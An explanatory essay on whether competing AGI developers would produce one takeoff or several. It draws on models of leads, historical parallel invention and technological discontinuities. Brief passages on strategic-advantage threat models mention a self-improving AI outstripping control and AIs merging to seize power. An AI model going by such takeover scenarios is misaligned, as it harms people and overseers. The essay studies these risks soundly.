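# Whether many AGI developers would produce one takeoff or several

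## What one takeoff or several would mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Several companies are trying to build one, and some of them may succeed at about the same time. One company could then get far ahead of the rest, or the whole group could advance together. The companies could also make the same leap one after another, some months apart. Or AI could keep improving at a familiar pace, with no period that anyone would later identify as a takeoff.

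People have argued about these possibilities since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some is about how to count takeoffs. Two observers could agree on when every event happened and still disagree about whether there had been one takeoff, five, or none.

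### The terms

Rival definitions of AGI imply different starting points for a takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and then checked and revised by human researchers, lists eight. One requires a system to do most human professions as well as a typical worker, and another requires it to match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One developer could be the first to meet the lower standard and a rival the first to meet the higher one, so who is ahead can depend on the definition. The report also distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and when it measurably affects society. The capability would probably exist first inside the company that built it, so a takeoff in ability could be complete there before customers or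 statisticians saw much of it.

Writers use "takeoff" even more loosely. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen ways they use the word. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff fast if the climb from roughly human level to strong superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord class a takeoff of a few months as fast, where Bostrom classes it as moderate. Another definition on the list, from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is based on economic growth. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is misleading here, because Christiano compares such a takeoff to the Industrial Revolution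 running 10 to 100 times faster, according to *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA.

The frontier is the best capability that any developer has at a given moment. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it. The same lead means a larger gap in capability when capability is rising faster.

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. Katja Grace, a researcher who has studied such jumps in the history of technology, measures them by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score has risen by 3 points a year and one advance adds 90 points at once, the discontinuity is thirty years. This measure requires a judgement about what the earlier trend was. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the nineteenth century as a difficult case, since technology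 advanced much faster then than the eighteenth-century trend would have suggested.

A rise can be both fast and continuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to Mount Everest. The mountain's face is continuous, since each point is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but it is still a bad place to ski.

### Five developers on one scale

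Suppose five developers all stand at 10 on some scale of ability, and each leaps to 100. The leaps come three months apart, so the last developer reaches 100 a year after the first. Does this count as one takeoff or five?

A plot of the frontier shows one leap, from 10 to 100 on the day the first developer leaps. The other four leaps don't change it, because they only bring developers to a level that somebody had already reached. A plot of a single developer's ability also shows one leap, though its date depends on the developer, and all five plots side by side show five. The average over the developers rises from 10 to 100 in five steps of 18 points over a year. With a few more developers, or a little noise in the measurements, the steps would look like a ramp.

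Now let each developer's rise take two years at a steady rate, and keep the starting dates three months apart.

| Months since the first developer began | Sudden leaps: frontier | Sudden leaps: average | Two-year rises: frontier | Two-year rises: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 28 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 100 | 64 | 32.5 | 16.75 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 32.5 |
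| 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.5 |
| 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

From month 12 to month 24, all five developers are advancing at once. The frontier and the average both rise throughout, with the average behind, so a chart of them would not show five separate takeoffs.

Which curve to draw depends on the concern. Anyone worried about what the most capable system might do needs the frontier curve, because a single dangerous system may be enough to cause the harm. Sarma and colleagues likewise advise tying safety and security measures to capability rather than waiting for wide deployment. A government that fears a rival needs the individual curves, especially the distance between the top two. The average comes closer to what an ordinary customer experiences, but it depends heavily on which developers are included. If the same five developers were in a field of a hundred, with the other ninety-five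 still at 10, their leaps would raise the average only from 10 to 14.5.

### The lead against the duration

Both versions of the example have a three-month lead and differ only in the duration of the rise, which is enough to make five separate leaps look like one. This suggests dividing the lead by the duration. If a rise takes one month, a developer with a three-month lead finishes before the next developer starts, and for a while the gap between them is the full 90 points. If a rise takes 24 months, the lead is an eighth of the duration, so the leader is never more than an eighth of the climb (about 11 points) ahead of its nearest follower. For a lead *L*, a duration *D* and a steady climb of height *H*, the largest gap between neighbours is *H* × *L*/*D*, or *H* if *L* is longer than *D*.

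This simple model is only meant to help readers follow the argument, and it leaves out a good deal. It holds the lead fixed, but followers may shorten the lead by copying the leader, or the leader may lengthen it by using its own AI for research. The model also caps the scale at 100, so everyone eventually reaches the same level. Without a cap, the leader could keep advancing.

Assuming a steady climb also understates the leader's advantage. If ability instead multiplies at a constant rate, it still goes from 10 to 100 in 24 months but gains most of its points towards the end. When the leader reaches 100, the second developer, three months behind, is at 75, so the gap is 25 points instead of 11. Bostrom had made this argument without the numbers. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his chapter as saying that, if the takeoff accelerates, a second project may begin its takeoff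 before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions by looking at speed alone. CeSIA expects a fast takeoff to favour a single leader, because the first system to improve rapidly could outrun the others, and a slow takeoff to give the others time to catch up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also associates slow, continuous progress with more actors. Both are right if the lead stays the same, but the outcome also depends on how long the lead is relative to the takeoff. If developers were one day apart in a one-week takeoff, the lead would be a seventh of the takeoff's duration, close to the eighth in the two-year example. If progress were steady, the takeoff would be about as widely shared as in that example.

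In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra considers how much a lead in AI would matter. She measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, superhuman AI arrives within months of full automation and then needs only days to months to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. A country with a six-month lead in AI could then be centuries ahead in weapons. For those who expect automated research to speed up progress only modestly, the same lead would matter little.

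Estimates of the duration are therefore as important as estimates of the lead, and they vary enormously. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model is the subject of the Astral Codex Ten post, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. A three-month lead would be a twelfth of that period, but many times longer than a takeoff that is fast in Bostrom's sense.

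### Two meanings of "several"

In the example, "several" means that different developers repeat one leap. It can also mean that different leaps follow one another. A new training method might lift the best systems from 10 to 40, and two years later an unrelated discovery might lift them from 40 to 100. Hanson describes economic history in this way, as a series of growth modes, each faster than the last. He has argued that machine intelligence could bring another mode, in which world output doubles within months.

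The frontier helps tell these meanings apart because only a new leap moves it. If five developers make the same leap, the frontier has one jump. Two successive leaps produce two jumps, even if one company makes both. If all five developers make both leaps, their individual curves have ten jumps in total, but the frontier still has only two.

How many breakthroughs occur and how many developers lead are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Even if AI advances through many breakthroughs, one company could still dominate by making all of them, or by making the first and using it to find the rest. Likewise, if rivals all match a leap within weeks, that is no reason to expect a second one.

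### Four outcomes and their defenders

In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of all others. Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be local, originally because he thought an AI able to improve itself would quickly outstrip the world's capacity to control it. Bostrom also took this possibility seriously, and thought a faster takeoff would leave a wider gap between projects.

In a shared takeoff, many developers advance together and none gets far ahead. Hanson has defended this view because he doubts that growth in ability will be extremely uneven between projects. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expects acceleration to be spread across the broader economy or a large firm, because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds the real thing, and that version would already transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff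 can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, pieced together a version of the argument from what he had heard people say, though he disputes its conclusion. In that version, growth would be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, trade and theft would spread it among many projects, and coalitions would form against any frontrunner. A shared takeoff need not be peaceful. A reader's comment beneath the catalogue of definitions distinguishes a collective takeoff, in which the rising systems do not compete in the short term, from a multipolar one, in which they do.

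In the sudden version of the five-developer example, the developers make the same jump separately, with some time between jumps. Few people openly argue for this outcome, and the catalogue has no entry for it, but it follows from combining two familiar opinions, Yudkowsky's that ability could rise very abruptly and Hanson's that no project will stay far ahead of the others for long. Hanson's succession of growth modes is the nearest thing to a defence of a sequence of different jumps.

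Gradual change means no takeoff at all. The philosopher William MacAskill is sceptical of takeoff in the economic sense, which the catalogue defines as perhaps more than 30% growth in a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for treating AI as a normal technology whose effects take decades to spread. Sarma and colleagues describe a related position about AI's abilities. Its holders think a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research and development from superintelligence, because algorithmic progress meets diminishing returns or because AI cannot easily speed up the supply of hardware and data. Christiano's slow takeoff does not belong in this group, despite its name.

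Local and shared takeoffs differ in how ability rises, which doesn't settle who ends up with power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, call an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. A shared takeoff might still lead to a unipolar outcome, and a local takeoff might not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is a superiority large enough to dominate the world if it chose to.

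### Concentrated in what respect

The AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers to place takeoffs on a spectrum from concentrated (within one organisation in one country) to distributed (across many organisations and countries), rather than divide them into fast and slow. The spectrum includes cases between local and shared takeoff, and it accounts for geography, which the five-developer example ignores. If all five developers are in one country and the nearest foreign developer is two years behind, the takeoff is distributed among firms but concentrated among states. The lead is then three months between firms and two years between countries.

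Matthew Barnett, in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agrees with Ngo that the subject is important but finds the word "concentrated" too vague. He separates three dimensions. Development is concentrated if a small number of actors produce most of the leading models, which one could measure by their share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. The provision of services is concentrated if few companies run the models for customers. Control is concentrated if few people decide what the systems do, and it can range from one government or person directing every major AI system to billions of users each setting their own tasks.

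Development, provision and control can be concentrated to different degrees. A single developer could license its model to many hosts, and a few hosts could let their customers direct and fine-tune the models as they please. When Barnett wrote, he saw clear signs that development was concentrating and moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, while control looked more diffuse. Counting products can therefore overstate the number of independent developers. CeSIA notes that most advanced systems might turn out to be fine-tuned versions of a few base models, in which case many apparent developers would depend on one developer's progress.

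Grace had raised a similar point in her notes on Bostrom. Copies of one AI might together surpass the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties controlled them. She thought this was the usual outcome for new technologies. Barnett applies the distinction to the fear that all powerful AIs might merge into one agent and seize power. He argues that this would require concentrated control, and that concentrated development or provision would not be enough.

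A reader objected that the three dimensions depend on one another, because whoever holds the model and the hardware can cut everyone else off, and expected them to do so during a takeoff. Barnett replied that Amazon owns its cloud servers but depends on the revenue from renting them out, so it leaves customers largely free to run what they like. He added that contracts and law could further protect AI users, as they protect people with money in a bank. He conceded that control might prove more concentrated than it had seemed, for instance if a government nationalised the industry, but he thought this would be a mistake about the facts rather than a flaw in the categories.

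He seems to be right about the categories, but the comparison with Amazon is weaker. Amazon rents out its servers partly because it could not use them all itself. A developer in the middle of a takeoff might get more value from running its own AI on AI research than any customer could get from the same computers. Rental income would then no longer be much of a reason to keep serving the public.

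## How often inventions arise in parallel

The three-month gaps between the five developers in the earlier example were an assumption. The length of a real lead depends partly on parallel invention, in which different people or teams make the same invention independently. If only one team would ever have found a way to build AGI, it would have no rival until somebody copied it, but if several teams were already close, a second AGI would follow soon even without copying. Researchers have collected evidence on parallel invention for about a century, mostly from fields far removed from AI.

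### Lists of cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel case they could find between 1420 and 1901. Kelly gives three examples from chemistry (the liquefaction of oxygen, the electrolysis of aluminium and the stereochemistry of carbon) in which the separate discoveries came within a month or so of one another. Ogburn and Thomas concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

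By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of parallel discovery, which he called "multiples", according to Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Construction Physics, 2025). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton complained that scholars treated multiples as rare oddities when they were frequent and typical. He pointed out that scientists, historians and Marxists had independently arrived at the idea of multiples over the centuries, so the idea was itself a multiple. He also argued that other people would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them to do it.

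The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies, almost every one was invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. He adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

A list of parallel cases can't establish how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. If Ogburn and Thomas drew their 148 cases from a history of 200 discoveries, parallel invention was the rule, but if there were 20,000, it happened less than 1% of the time. Merton noticed that historians also usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. Two successes would suggest an easy problem if three teams had tried it, but a very hard one if three hundred had.

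Merton's multiples also include cases in which someone unknowingly repeated a discovery made years earlier. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, distinguishes simultaneous discovery from repeated discovery. Both kinds suggest that an idea did not depend on one person, but only simultaneous discovery implies that the first discoverer had a short lead.

### Attempts at a rate

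To estimate a rate, researchers need a whole population of ideas, including those that only one team had. The economist Matt Clancy collects several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*, which is the source of the figures for papers and patents below. He begins with a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who questioned 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Hagstrom found that 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, and 16% more than once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects and ran a constant risk, so he doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project. At that rate, someone who completed forty projects would have about a 64% chance of being beaten to a result at least once.

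Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins and usually deposit their results before publication in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps them confidential until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein could therefore see when a second team had finished its work before the first team's paper was published. Between 1999 and 2017 this happened for 2.9% of proteins, counting very closely related proteins as the same one.

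Painter and colleagues looked for new technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine, reasoning that a new word often marks an idea borrowed from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in two or more papers published in the same year. Clancy thinks the share introduced independently is closer to 2% or 3%, since one author may have written several of those papers.

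Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously treats every one as a true case of parallel invention and compares them with the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the years in which the disputes probably began. The result is about 0.02%. (Potter quotes this as a yearly rate, but it is a share of patents.)

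Patent interferences must miss many near ties. An inventor who learns that a rival has already patented the idea has little reason to apply, and so may leave no record. Scientific journals sometimes publish two teams' papers side by side so that both get credit, but the innovation researcher Michaël Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge that technological invention has no such arrangement.

Clancy also tried to estimate reinvention from rejected patent applications. Within a decade, examiners had cited about 14% of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application. He estimates that at most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to block the application, which implies that at most about 8% of patents are reinvented per decade. He puts little weight on this figure because some applicants may have known about the earlier patent and tried to patent a variation of it, while other people who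 could have reinvented something may have searched the records and given up.

Potter looked only at major inventions. He took the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched the history of each for independent efforts. He counted three kinds: a written description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, a serious attempt to build the invention on a plausible principle, and a success or near-success. He found at least one kind of parallel effort for 105 inventions (55%), and parallel successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). The overall share changed little between 1800 and 1970 and was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

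Potter had to use some judgement in deciding which efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked backwards from it. Potter tried to exclude purely derivative work like this. Where the evidence was unclear, he generally trusted historians who called the efforts independent, and he kept some inventors who may have known a little about their rivals.

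### Why the rates differ so much

Potter's 55% is more than two thousand times the figure from patent interferences. Some of the difference comes from what he counted. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a design similar to the transistor in 1926, though he probably never built one and could hardly have made it work with the materials of the time. His patent came to light in 1948, when Bell Labs was preparing its own. Potter counts this as a parallel effort, which is reasonable because he wants to know whether someone else would have had the idea. But the two patents were 22 years apart, and Lilienfeld was never a rival with a working transistor. Hill and Stein, by contrast, counted only finished work that overlapped in time.

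The 72 successes and near-successes make a fairer comparison, and they are still about 13 times as common as Hill and Stein's cases. Clancy's explanation is that many people pursue an idea when they can see in advance that it will be important, and Potter largely agrees. Most papers and patents are minor, so few other people would have produced them, whereas Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history.

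Structural biology offers the best test of this explanation. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would earn, using facts available before any work began, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More groups worked on the proteins predicted to earn more citations. The most popular cluster of related proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved also earned more citations, 26 over five years against 17 for the rest. Similarly, Hagstrom found in 1966 that more heavily cited scientists were more likely to report that somebody had beaten them to a result.

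Clancy then works out what would happen if an idea's discoverer gave up. Suppose there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody does so in a given year is 97% to 98%, and over twenty years it is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

So the idea would more likely than not stay undiscovered for two decades. If the 2% to 3% applies to a two-year project, the chance of that rises to 74–82%. For an important idea, the yearly chance of discovery might be 10%, which makes the chance of a twenty-year wait only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The 10% is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, but it shows how sharply the chance of a long wait depends on the number of searchers.

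The two writers disagree about discoveries whose importance becomes clear only later. Clancy expects few people to look for these, which would make them easy to miss. Potter thinks the danger may be small, because his list includes some of these discoveries, such as electrical induction, and still shows a high rate of parallel effort. He admits that this evidence is weak, because he did not separate out the inventions that people recognised as important beforehand. Rivals are also easier to find for a famous invention, because historians have looked for them.

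Many people are trying to build AGI, and several companies are spending heavily to reach it. Some of the ideas needed along the way may get much less attention. For example, a change in training method could turn out to be essential even though it seemed too minor at first for more than one team to try.

### The expected lead

Parallel invention can be common even when the first team has a long lead. A simple model of waiting times gives a rough estimate of the lead. Suppose *n* teams work independently on the same problem, each with a success rate of *r* per year. At a rate of 0.5, a single team would take two years on average. Suppose also that a team is no closer to success after a year of searching than it was at the start.

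While all *n* teams are searching, their rates add up to *nr*, so the first success comes after an average of 1/(*nr*) years. The other *n* − 1 teams then have a combined rate of (*n* − 1)*r*, so the expected lead, which is the average wait between the first and second successes, is 1/((*n* − 1)*r*) years. For five teams with a rate of 0.5 per year each, the first success comes after an average of 0.4 years, and the expected lead is 0.5 years.

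| Success | Teams still searching | Further wait | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Second | 4 | 6 months | 10.8 months |
| Third | 3 | 8 months | 18.8 months |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 months | 30.8 months |
| Fifth | 1 | 24 months | 54.8 months |

The last team arrives more than four years after the first, even though all five are equally good. A long gap between the first and last developers therefore doesn't prove that the first had any special ability.

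The lead averages six months in this model, but there is a 39% chance that it will be shorter than three months and a 14% chance that it will be longer than a year. The average lead would be a quarter as long as a two-year takeoff, but six times as long as a one-month takeoff.

The average lead depends on the combined rate at which everyone except the leader would make the invention, which Clancy's calculation also uses. A combined rate of 2% to 3% a year implies an average lead of roughly 33 to 50 years, and 10% implies about ten years. An average lead of six months would require a combined rate of 2 per year, far above any rate in the evidence on papers. Close races suggest that rates that high do occur, such as the one for the telephone, in which Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, but famous close finishes are a poor guide to the usual gap.

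Merton warned that funders who tried to avoid wasteful duplication by giving only one or a few grants for each problem might prevent its solution for a time. In the model, cutting the field from five teams to two delays the first success from 4.8 months to a year and lengthens the expected lead from six months to two years. If the five teams instead merge into two without losing any effort, so that the total rate stays at 2.5, the first success still comes after 4.8 months. The expected lead then rises only from 6 to 9.6 months, though merging all five into one would leave no second team.

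The lottery assumption is the model's weakest part, because a team's research usually builds on its earlier work. Suppose each team must complete ten steps in order, at an average rate of five per year, so that it still needs two years on average. With five teams, the first team's expected lead over the second falls only from six months to about four, but its expected lead over the last falls from 50 months to about 17. The model also assumes that the other teams learn nothing from the first success, but real rivals can start imitating an invention as soon as they know of it.

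### Shared inputs and secret insights

The model treats the teams as independent, but inventors often depend on the same earlier ideas and technologies. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus on population growth. Potter argues more generally that inventors draw on the same pool of technologies and materials, so they tend to converge on similar solutions. For example, once people understood the basic properties of electricity, many thought of using it to send signals, drive machines or produce light.

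When an input becomes available to every team at once, it shortens the gap between their successes. Suppose five teams cannot succeed until a new component comes on the market, after which each has a success rate of 6 per year, or an average wait of two months. Even if they all waited ten years for the component, that delay adds nothing to the first team's lead. On average, the first team succeeds 12 days after the component arrives, the second about 15 days later, and the last about four months after the first.

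However, inventors with access to the same input do not always succeed at about the same time. Powered flight required an engine that was light enough for its power. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), such engines appeared around 1880, which made an aeroplane feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Marginal Revolution considers this only slightly late, and it is by the standards of technological history, but for some fifteen years anyone could have bought or built the engine. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) attributes much of the Wrights' success to their talent for gathering information about what would fly, which let them find a working design far faster than their competitors, who spent years building machines that failed.

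Private knowledge of this kind lengthens a lead. Suppose one team has an insight that gives it a rate of 2 per year, while each of its four rivals has a rate of 0.1. The team with the insight has an 83% chance of succeeding first, and if it does, its expected lead is two and a half years. If all five teams had the insight, the expected lead would be six weeks.

The lead therefore depends heavily on how long the insight stays private. In Construction Physics' *The Invention Algorithm*, Potter argues from many case histories that an inventor's first milestone is nearly always a basic concept, meaning a rough arrangement of parts and physical effects that should do the job, and that having it makes the rest of the search considerably easier. If he is right, a rival who learns only the concept gains a good part of the advantage. Merton observed that scientists become secretive early in their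 work, when hiding a concept would be most valuable, because they fear someone else will get there first.

An insight can also stay private without anyone hiding it. The physicist Charles Townes invented the maser, the forerunner of the laser, by combining stimulated emission, in which radiation prompts molecules to give off more radiation, with an oscillator that uses feedback. Physicists had known about stimulated emission for over 30 years, and engineers were familiar with feedback oscillators. Construction Physics' *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* quotes the historian Joan Bromberg, who thinks the delay occurred because American physicists and engineers in 1951 did not yet know enough about each other's fields to combine the two ideas. A team with an unusual mix of expertise could hold a long lead even if all the ideas it used were public.

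### When communities lose contact

If inventions were inevitable, two groups of scientists who stopped communicating should keep making the same discoveries. The First World War was close to a test of this, because journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. Clancy describes work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side dropped by 85%.

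The three researchers then compared paper titles. They translated the titles into English, reduced the words to their stems, and measured how closely each title matched the five most similar titles from its own side and from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper resembled papers from Germany and its allies about as much as it resembled other American ones. During the war, the two sides' work grew less similar each year. This stopped once journals began to circulate again, but the topics did not fully converge, and relations remained cool.

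These titles record what scientists chose to study, and a difference in topics does not imply a failure to make the same discovery. If German and American chemists had taken up the same problem in 1916, they might well have solved it in the same way. The effect on invention could still be large, because people rarely solve problems they are not working on.

The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer, and some of the evidence from it concerns results as well as topics. In a 2012 study that Clancy also summarises, Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built up a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, solved a famous problem of David Hilbert's and founded the field of symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size and breadth of their community would suggest. The Harvard mathematician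 Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed around 1990, he took it to a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. American citations of Soviet papers rose sharply in the same period.

Two decades is a very long lead, and it arose between large, capable communities. But the Soviet case is weaker evidence against parallel discovery than that lead suggests. Borjas and Doran found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics didn't much change the total number of papers or their citations. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that the Americans may have discovered them independently. He compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would probably grow in much the same way whoever did the research,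 but whose branches and twigs could easily have come out differently.

Competing AI developers are much less isolated from each other than Soviet and American mathematicians were, and unlike most of those mathematicians, they share a goal. Clancy's account suggests that if they kept more of their research secret, their methods would diverge before their goals did. Several could still reach AGI, but developers might take a long time to make any obscure discovery that a rival's approach depended on.

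Clancy proposes testing his account by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers in mathematics that never reached the West during the Cold War and counting how many had an independent American counterpart. A high count would support the view that important discoveries rarely depend on one community. If the count were low, even a very important result could have remained known to only one side for decades.

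## How large past jumps were and how soon rivals matched them

After one team succeeds, its rivals know that success is possible and may be able to learn how it was done. The length of the team's lead then depends on how close its rivals already were and how quickly they can copy it. The importance of that lead depends on how much the first success improved on existing technology. A year's lead in a slightly better steam engine matters much less than a year's lead in a weapon that nobody else can match. Researchers have measured both the size of jumps and the speed of imitation, though rarely together.

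### Measuring a jump

The research group AI Impacts has assembled a large collection of past jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, Katja Grace and her colleagues began with about ninety suggestions. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or hoped for a cash reward, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each promising case, they looked for a quantity with a usable history, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. They dropped many cases for lack of data and avoided quantities that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

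The researchers converted each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years since the previous measurement. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and a new development adds 200 units after five years, the jump counts as 95 years rather than 100. Because of this subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once doesn't count as a jump.

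Many trends grow by a percentage each year, and for these the conversion to years of progress uses doublings. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that the power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. The step from 2 to 4,500 is about eleven more, so these rounded figures give a jump of about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. Using fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The estimate stays above 3,000 years if the trend is treated as a straight line or if early gunpowder is left out.

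The size of other jumps depends more on the choice of trend. The SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace and her colleagues compared it with British warships and found a jump equal to around 400 years of earlier progress. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

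### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and 63 events caused these jumps. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large, meaning more than a hundred years' progress, and robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend.

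| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
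| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
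| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large, robust jump. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump, and they call it a loose upper bound. But they may have missed some jumps, since they examined certain trends only for limited periods and had little data from before 1800. Grace expects mistakes in the details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries. AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years when it wrote *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which called them rare. Grace now thinks they are more common than she had believed, though still not very common. Neither of the study's two AI measures,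 chess ratings and image recognition errors, had a jump of even ten years.

The count also depends on what people measure. The sixteen trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of all kinds, against 0.7 for the other trends. A builder can push one feature very far by neglecting the rest. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired higher than anything before it, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

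Even the atomic bomb shows no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar, though the comparison is rough. AI Impacts estimates that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 to produce for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole programme is shared among the first nine bombs. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The price of the bomb comes from an anecdote, and the price of TNT leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb.

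Some of the jumps came from steady progress that had not yet shown up in the record. Aircraft grew faster year by year from 1903, but ships held the Atlantic speed record until an aeroplane could fly the 1,600 or so miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did this in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liner. The first intercontinental missile had to be a jump in speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross an ocean unless it starts coasting at a speed far beyond that of any aircraft of the time. Grace thinks that someone watching the trend in rockets could have forecast the jump.

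In such cases the size of the jump is weak evidence of the size of the lead, because the jump is measured against the old technology, while the lead depends on rivals working on the new one. Suppose two aircraft makers extend their planes' range at the same rate, one a year behind the other. The first to cross the Atlantic beats ships by what would have been centuries of progress in ships, and the second does the same a year later.

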